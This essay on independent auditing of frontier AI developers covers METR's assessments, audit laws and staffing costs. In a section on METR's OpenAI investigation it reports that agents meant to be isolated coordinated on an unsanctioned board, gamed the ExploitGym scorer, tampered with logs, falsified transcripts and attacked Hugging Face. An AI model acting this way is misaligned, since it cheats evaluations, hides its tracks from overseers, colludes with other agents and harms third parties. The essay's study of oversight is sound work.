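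The largest published result of such access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI doing part of the research. If each model helps build the next, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than a company, its assessors or a government expects.

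METR's staff worked on their assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 1,100 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Its staff also saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

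Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

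acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

METR's main estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, meaning that a score that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4.

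The result also depends on whether the earlier period was normal. Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025. If its usual pace was 12 points a year, the acceleration in the example above falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. Benchmark scores are also a limited measure of progress, because a model can improve quickly at tasks with clear answers without improving as much at choosing which experiment to run.

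METR found it harder to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. It guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace doubled and the causes add up, AI would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, and other causes would have added the remaining 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, but thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

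Interviews helped explain how AI might speed up research. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. In informal polls, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly gave these polls little weight. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still spend most of the week waiting for a training run to finish.

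METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the same information would also be commercially valuable to its competitors.

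The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Competent readers can draw different conclusions from ambiguous evidence, so the answer can depend on who sees it, whereas one reader may be enough for decisive evidence, on which they would probably agree. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

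In November, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a 4 December reply, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, had made a similar concession after METR published.

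A company's good reasons for not publishing information may not justify keeping it from everyone. Anthropic could let a second assessor read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules and say publicly whether it agreed with METR. Competitors would learn nothing from this as long as the second assessor was as careful as METR.

Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. A larger team could have held more than 15 interviews and analysed the data in more ways, but it still could not have completed the check that Anthropic withdrew or published the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

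Access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

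A reader of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider could hardly have made that case from the public report alone.

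### Six days with the records of the Hugging Face attack

METR's August investigation at OpenAI had few important redactions but very little time. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They took no payment. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

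The team established the main course of events. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a general way to cheat on it within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results. They also tried to tamper with logs.

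The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked. If they had wanted to harm it, a company trying to prevent a repeat would need to look for hostility in its models. If they were trying to get a better score, almost any scored test could produce similar behaviour. But the investigators had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote, and agents that were willing to cheat may not have written honestly.

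noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were falsified. At that rate, about 90 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts would be unreliable. Investigators who find some of the fakes cannot be sure that they have found them all.

People could have checked only a tiny part of the evidence by hand. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them, enough to read about three transcripts of a million tokens at 50 hours each. The team therefore relied on AI to read the rest. Extra staff would have made the investigation noticeably more reliable. Thirty people could have read about 29 transcripts, which is still a small sample, but if the AI had misread 5% of transcripts, they would have had a 77% chance of reading at least one of those, compared with 14% for three people.

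They would not have changed the investigation's scope. OpenAI dated the incident to 7–13 July, and the team looked mostly at that week. OpenAI had also described earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure, which fell outside those dates. Investigators who start from the company's start date can't easily tell whether earlier warnings were ignored.

The team also studied the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI managers' decisions. It could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not examine the New York Times's report that executives had dismissed internal warnings. Checking that report would require emails, minutes and interviews with people who might have something to lose, and OpenAI would have to agree to provide them.

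METR's November agreement with OpenAI fills part of the gap by covering misbehaviour during a large training run. But it focuses on one run, so problems in smaller runs would probably go unnoticed.

### Whether METR is a real check on Anthropic

Gyges published his criticism on 16 September, before Anthropic announced the terms and METR published its November findings. He argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it had no lasting authority there. He also said that presenting METR as a meaningful check looked like an attempt to evade oversight. Readers can now judge parts of this argument by the results of work published since then.

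The charge that outside assessors lack independence looks weaker than it did. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic still kept working with METR and gave it broader access in the autumn.

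METR's November finding is weaker evidence of independence than it appears. It contradicted the emphasis of Anthropic's public report, but METR was also publicly reporting that Anthropic was improving its models unusually fast, ten days after the company filed to sell shares. Investors may well have liked that. A better test will come when METR finds something that would embarrass Anthropic and cost it money.

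METR still has social ties to people it audits. By the accountants' standards that Gyges would apply, living with or dating them would generally be a conflict of interest. METR mostly responds by disclosing conflicts. It reported that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. The review was a sensible precaution, because one person with a conflict can influence much of the result on a team of two and a half full-time equivalents.

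METR says that AI companies have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing the tokens would be inconvenient, but METR could presumably buy more, since it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. It could not buy replacement access, and it notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Disclosing this helps readers allow for the pressure on METR but does not remove it.

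Gyges is most convincing on authority. Anthropic decided what METR could see, dropped one of its checks and removed most of its best evidence from the public report, and METR could only object. METR has previously denied that it was an auditor or provided meaningful oversight, which is honest but partly concedes the criticism. Anthropic replies that METR can publish its conclusions without the company's approval. This gives METR real power because a damaging conclusion could alarm customers, investors and politicians. But it works only if those people react, whereas a bank examiner can order a correction even when nobody outside the bank is watching.

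Whether METR has enough people depends on what Anthropic and the public expect of it. Two and a half people produced a careful answer to one question in eleven weeks. Amodei's pledge was much broader, covering the company's safety commitments, its incidents and the alignment of its models throughout training. Six people would have to choose a few of these at a time, and Anthropic should not treat the rest as checked.

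### When assessors come to share the company's view

Some critics worry more about the ties assessors form on the job than about the ones they bring to it. Chiodo and Edwards both fear that people who work in a company's offices will come to identify with its staff. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are too new to show whether this happens to embedded AI assessors.

Friendship is not the only danger, because an assessor also relies on engineers to explain the data, and their explanations usually come with the company's assumptions. After a few months, the assessor may accept that a certain alarm is always a false positive because everyone in the office believes it. This can happen without any pressure. The assessor may even have good reason to believe it, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

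Ongoing access gives assessors time to understand a company properly, but also time to absorb its outlook. METR's earlier visits were short enough to limit this problem. It spent six days at OpenAI in August, and its tests of internal monitoring at both companies took three weeks each. Replacing a long-term team every six months would also help, but would waste much of what the team had learned about the company.

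Another safeguard is to have colleagues who never visit the company read the same evidence and write down their conclusions before hearing those of the embedded team. If the embedded team repeatedly took a more favourable view, the assessor would have reason to suspect bias. This requires spare staff as skilled as the people on site. A larger staff can therefore help an assessor stay independent as well as do more work, but an assessor with only a few dozen employees and several companies to visit has few people to spare.

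Redactions make the problem worse by preventing outsiders from making this comparison themselves. If METR's team had become too sympathetic to Anthropic by October, readers of the public report would have few clues, because it omits most of the evidence that might expose the bias.

### What one or two people can find in three weeks

Small teams have been most productive when looking for weaknesses in a particular system. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks.

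These teams did not need to examine everything, because one example is enough to prove that a system has a weakness. Neither exercise alone could show how many weaknesses the teams missed, though there are probably more if one person can find several in three weeks.

A second team could help to estimate how many weaknesses remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 10 weaknesses and another, working separately, finds eight, including four (40%) of the first team's 10. If the second team also found about 40% of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total (8 ÷ 0.4). Together the teams have found 14 different ones, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, but even a rough estimate is more useful to a board than a list of weaknesses already found.

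This is one of the clearest cases for sending more people, and it would take little extra work. Two people working for three weeks is 240 hours, so a second team of the same size would need about another 240. Both teams would need the company's permission, and they would have to avoid comparing notes until they had finished.

Assessors also need to return to check that the problems they found have been fixed. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed to another assessment of the monitoring system, which would be a good opportunity to verify the fixes.

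## What laws and proposed standards ask of auditors

METR can assess Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. A law can remove that choice by requiring outside audits and giving auditors a right to see the evidence. One American state has passed such a law, and lawmakers in Massachusetts and Washington have proposed stricter ones.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported. It was then the only American AI law to require an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). The act covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must each hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with the act's main section.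 That section requires them to publish and follow a safety framework, but leaves most of the content to them. The audit therefore mostly tests companies against their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out.

Massachusetts senators attached AI rules to a $575 million economic development bill and passed it on 24 July, according to *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026). The House had passed its own version without the AI rules. Six negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a text since 30 July. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that they still had not agreed on 3 December and that the bill will die unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January. Neither chamber held a roll-call vote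 in the last week of November, according to *Beacon Hill Roll Call* (Katzen, 2026).

The Massachusetts Senate's amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois and an independent evaluation of each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The evaluators would judge how dangerous the models are, review the company's latest risk report and record where they disagree with it. Both duties would start on 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The January date may well pass before the bill becomes law.

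AI companies disagree about the proposal. OpenAI warned that it would cause confusion, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic parted ways with other technology companies over it.

The federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

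The bill would set audit requirements by company size. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years, would need a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to judge both whether its safety framework is good enough and whether staff follow it.

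The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet binding duties in the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still meet the act's duties in some other way. The act lets the Commission fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement is due to begin in August 2026.

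| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who needs an outside check | How often | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Every year | The act's publication duties and the company's own framework |
| Massachusetts amendment | Passed by the Senate only, in negotiation | Large frontier developers | Audit every year, evaluation at least every 120 days | The state's rules for the audit, and the level of danger for the evaluation |
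| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Introduced, no House vote | Over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion or more in AI spending in three years | Every year | The company's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Introduced, no House vote | Over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion or more in AI spending in three years | Continuous, with a report at least every six months | Whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
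| EU code | Voluntary, tied to binding duties | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | As part of assessing a model, with exceptions | The code's evaluation standards and the company's own limits on risk |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with foreign rules and finds four recurring measures, which do not include outside auditing: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

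### Skills, independence and resources

Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience "employing or contracting with" people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The FRONTIER Act and the Massachusetts amendment use almost the same words for compliance audits. An accounting firm could probably meet this requirement if it had once hired a specialist on contract, even if none of the people it sends to the company has ever tested a frontier model.

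The Illinois test of auditor independence is similarly loose. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. That rules out owning shares, but it doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, so an auditor might earn nearly all of it from one AI company and still qualify. It is also unclear whether a commercial alliance like PwC's with Anthropic counts as a financial interest.

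The Massachusetts Senate chose a stricter test, under which an auditor or evaluator may have "no financial, operational or management dependence" on the company. The auditor or evaluator would have to certify this to the state's attorney general before each job and list its sources of funding and its other recent work for the company. Read strictly, the test could exclude some of the best assessors. METR, for example, takes no money from frontier AI companies but uses free tokens from them in its research, which someone could argue is operational dependence.

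None of the American texts sets a minimum number of staff, hours or computer runs. The EU code comes closest by asking companies to give evaluation teams adequate time, computing power and staff, but "adequate" is open to interpretation. The code also excuses a company from outside evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. This is fair while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens a company's incentive to help end the shortage.

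Illinois's requirements may still make auditors' capacity easier to judge. Each audit report must list the people involved and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. The company must publish the report, with any permitted redactions. If companies don't redact the lists, the public can count how many people audit each large developer from 2028.

Auditors' rights to evidence also vary. Auditors in Illinois may see all "materials" they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the state's act does not expressly entitle them to interview staff. If Chiodo is right that auditors mainly need access to people, this is a serious gap. The FRONTIER Act would also give auditors access to personnel and systems. The Massachusetts evaluators could use the company's most capable models and ask questions that the company must reasonably answer.

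All three American schemes would allow redactions, but they differ in who could check them. Illinois gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report, according to DLA Piper, so officials there may know no more than the public. Massachusetts would have evaluators judge whether the redactions in the company's risk report are appropriate. The federal bill would let the Commerce Department and the attorney general read a verifier's full report, and let officials challenge redactions they thought too broad. If the federal bill's rule had applied to METR's work at Anthropic, the company could still have kept the evidence from competitors, but not from the government.

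### How a federal licence would change an auditor's incentives

Licensed verifiers would have far more authority than embedded assessors do now. A verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not see the final version first and press for softer findings. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would address the findings, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

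The bill would also punish leniency by revoking a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the company failed to carry out. Losing the licence would mean losing every client at once, which is the "collateral bond" in DeAngelo's theory. But a verifier could protect itself by warning about everything, and officials may then stop reading the warnings.

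However, the same bill largely removes the threat of lawsuits, which Simunic and Stein thought mattered more to auditors than lost fees. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury that it caused by wilful misconduct. A small non-profit could hardly afford to judge a model whose failure might cost billions without this immunity, but the immunity leaves the loss of a licence as the main deterrent, and officials may hesitate to revoke one when there are few other verifiers.

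The bill's measure of safety is also hard to apply. A verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, although nobody can reliably estimate either. A useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, values this flexibility because detailed technical standards written into law would soon go out of date. That is a good argument against fixed tests, but the flexibility leaves most of the judgement to the verifier the company chooses.

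### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit report justifies. At lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. At higher levels, they examine more of the company. The last column of the table gives rough estimates of the time and staff needed, based on the work of METR and Apollo so far.

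| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Access | Likely time and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Whether claims about a particular system hold, if the company's information is right | The system and selected non-public information, as in the best work up to early 2026 | 1 to 3 people for 3 to 11 weeks |
| AAL-2 | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks well | More internal records and staff, and less reliance on the company's statements | 6 to 12 people for several months |
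| AAL-3 | Much the same, with few assumptions left unchecked | Broad access and ways to confirm records independently | A permanent team of dozens |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Enough to expose hidden models, training or computing | Probably a permanent team larger still, with tools that do not yet exist |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two highest levels technically and organisationally impossible for now. METR's autumn work at Anthropic probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR had broad access to internal data, but Anthropic dropped the planned check on how it divides its computing power. Under the proposal, auditors should see that information.

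The levels would make the accord's promise of an external auditor easier to interpret, because a company would have to announce which level it paid for. They also tie an audit's resources to the conclusion the auditor wants to reach rather than to the company's headcount. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which stand to gain work if companies adopt the scheme, although listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

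Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, such as which model and safeguards the company was using, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them changed. An annual audit in Illinois could then be out of date within weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model about every 110 days, so the 120-day cycle in Massachusetts is a sensible minimum.

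*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a 2025 paper by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, sets out practical choices for compliance audits: who does the review, what information they use, how they judge compliance, what they publish, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. For each choice, it gives a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. A company could start with a modest review and expand it, or mix the options, such as by giving reviewers wide access but publishing only a summary. The paper acknowledges that reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation.

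The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several frontier AI companies, considers outside assessment suitable in some cases, mainly where outsiders can confirm or add to a company's own testing. This approach is sensible for technical tests, since an outsider who knows less than the company's staff may add little. But it lets the company decide when it needs checking, and an outside opinion is most valuable when the company is wrongly confident in its own judgment.

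### How much work the Massachusetts schedule would create

If the Massachusetts rules applied to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, each company would need an evaluation every 120 days, or three a year. The five companies together would need 15 evaluations a year, plus five compliance audits.

The Massachusetts amendment does not specify how deep an evaluation must go, so the estimate below has to assume a length, based on four topics per evaluation. Three come from the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk: help with weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight; and escape from human control. The fourth is the automation of AI research, which the amendment specifically requires evaluators to assess.

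The low case covers one model per company and allows 120 hours per topic, the time one METR employee spent testing a monitoring system. The central case allows 400 hours per topic, and the high case allows 1,100, about what METR spent on a single question at Anthropic. Both of these cases add a second model, such as one the company uses only internally, at half the time per topic because the tools already exist. For the compliance audit, the central case uses the earlier example of 20 controls at 100 hours each.

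| Assumption or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per compliance audit | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Models per evaluation | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hours per topic, first model | 120 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Hours per topic, second model | none | 200 | 550 |
| Hours to review the risk report and write up | 120 | 400 | 400 |
| Hours per evaluation | 600 | 2,800 | 7,000 |
| Hours per company per year | 2,300 | 10,400 | 25,000 |
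| Hours for five companies | 11,500 | 52,000 | 125,000 |
| Full-time staff, at 1,800 hours a year each | 6 | 29 | 69 |

The central case would occupy 29 people, equivalent to most of METR's staff of 35 in August. As a rough check, evaluating five companies at the pace of Apollo's pilot, which took six people four months, would take 30 people, and the audits would take about six more. These figures leave out managers, security staff, follow-up visits and the time of the companies' own employees.

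The staffing estimate depends much more on how deep each evaluation goes than on how often it happens. A fourth round each year would raise the central estimate from 29 people to 37, while allowing 1,100 hours per topic instead of 400 would raise it to about 64. Lawmakers who specify only a frequency therefore leave the most important number, the hours per topic, undecided. A company could meet the 120-day deadline using the low estimate and get an evaluation that barely repeats the company's own tests.

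Deadlines could also force evaluations to overlap. If all five companies needed an evaluation in the same eight weeks, the evaluations would take 44 people at once in the central case.

About a fifth of the hours in the central estimate are for compliance audits, which accounting or cybersecurity firms could learn to do. The evaluations would still need about 23 specialists, and finding them would be harder than paying them. Even at METR's top advertised salary, all 29 people would cost $14.6 million a year, which is less than Anthropic's revenue in two hours.

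### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

Payment from a common fund has the best experimental support, because it was part of the package that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. Each AI company would pay a levy into the fund, which would pay the auditors, so no company could threaten to withhold its auditor's fee. If the levy were a percentage of computing costs, it would grow with the company. A rate of 0.1% would raise about $18 million a year from Anthropic alone, enough to pay all 29 people in the central estimate.

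Someone has to run an audit fund and decide how much work each company needs, and a cautious manager might fund only the cheapest audits. Political support is also uncertain. The Massachusetts Senate made public or pooled funding depend on money that the legislature has yet to grant, and would let companies pay their auditors directly until then. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, and could extend that charge to audits.

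A fund does not help much if the company can still pick a lenient auditor. Having a regulator assign auditors would prevent this and let officials send people with the right skills for a particular risk. But the regulator would need to understand the work well enough to choose, and could face political pressure to send someone friendly. With so few qualified teams, some companies would get an assessor that has just worked for a competitor. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company chooses its verifier, but the Commerce Department can order an additional assessment to reproduce the findings. Repeating a few randomly chosen assessments each year would work much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

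Rotation rules limit how long an auditor can work for one company, so that the two don't grow too used to each other. European law makes most listed companies change audit firm at least every ten years, while American law requires only a new lead partner every five. The best argument for rotation, drawn from DeAngelo's theory, is that an auditor that must leave soon has fewer future fees to protect. The obvious drawback is that the departing auditor's knowledge of the company is lost. A fixed term of about three years that the company cannot end early would give most of the protection without new auditors constantly having to relearn the company.

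Joint audits put two assessors on the same company. France has long required companies that publish group accounts to appoint two audit firms. If each team finds 60% of the faults and their misses are independent, together they find 84% (1 − 0.4²). The gain would be smaller than this because both teams would miss many of the same difficult faults. Each team would also take a greater risk by staying silent about a fault, because the other has seen the same evidence. A joint audit would need nearly twice the staff, or about 58 people in the central estimate. While specialists are so scarce, joint work makes more sense for a few critical questions, such as whether a model can escape its monitoring, than for whole audits.

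### Accreditation, standards bodies and government examiners

The White House accord does not define who counts as a qualified auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, clear methods and independent review of the auditors' own work. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if only accredited firms were allowed to do these assessments. The argument is still sound, particularly the point that evaluators should not judge controls they helped to design.

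Accreditation would help most with firms that know how to audit but not what to look for in a model. It would mainly burden newcomers. A cybersecurity firm already has the manuals, insurance and training records that accreditors like to see, while five excellent researchers may have none of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers and specialist endorsements, which would let a small group qualify for one kind of test. Accreditors could also require candidates to find faults planted in a practice system, a test that would be harder to pass with paperwork.

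An industry standards body could move faster than a legislature and draw on people who know how the models work. Desai cites a new joint offering from AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. But companies that write their own standards tend to write ones they can already meet. American accountants largely supervised themselves until Enron collapsed and Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI, which could discipline auditors and would need government approval for its standards. It would compete with existing employers for the same specialists, but a dozen inspectors could cover a field this small.

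Government examiners working inside AI companies, like those inside banks, would best answer the complaint that METR has no authority. They could read secrets that a company would not show a private firm with other clients. But a government would struggle to match the pay at AI companies, and a new administration could redirect or dismiss the examiners. The examiners might also come to defer to the companies, as some bank examiners did to banks. A small group of examiners who choose and check private assessors would need fewer specialists than a group that did all the testing itself.

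These remedies address different weaknesses, so one cannot replace another. Paying auditors centrally would not give an accountant the skills to test a model, and an accredited assessor could still lose its access for reporting something unwelcome. A fund and a fixed term would probably increase independence the most while requiring the fewest extra staff. Joint audits would be the hardest to staff.

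### Costs for smaller developers and the risk of box-ticking

Heavy requirements could favour the largest companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. In the central estimate, a year of checks takes 10,400 hours, the work of nearly six people, who would cost up to $2.9 million at METR's top salary. That is about 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and about 0.004% for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. Desai also warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps.

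The size thresholds answer much of this objection, since Illinois exempts start-ups with little revenue. But a company can train a dangerous model before earning much from it. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by counting development spending as well as revenue. Its revenue threshold is low for compliance audits and much higher for verifiers, but a well-funded company with no sales would still be exempt from both. A threshold based only on spending or computing power would cover such a company.

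For the large companies, the greater danger is that audits become box-ticking. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has written such standards for the safety of frontier models. Auditors may fall back on familiar checks, confirming that a policy exists and that the right person signed a form. A company could then pass its audit by writing a vague framework that is easy to follow.

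The penalties would also do little to discourage this. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes and $3 million in less than half an hour. The federal bill's penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day would be more serious, especially if a company refused an auditor access for months.

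The Massachusetts amendment would make box-ticking harder by requiring an opinion on substance. An evaluator would have to record whether it disagrees with any claim in the company's risk report, including the overall level of risk, so it would be on record with a judgment that later events might prove wrong. The attorney general could also rate evaluators partly on their record of finding real problems, although a rating that takes account of feedback from the companies could reward the most agreeable evaluators.

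The first audits in Massachusetts could be finished before these safeguards are in place, because the attorney general would have up to a year after the law takes effect to produce the plan for standards and funding. The FRONTIER Act would avoid that problem by delaying the verifier requirement until a year after the government licenses the first organisation with room to take on a client. But if no organisation qualifies, the requirement would never begin, so companies that dislike it would have a reason to keep hiring the people who could start a verifier. The Act would also have the GAO report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.
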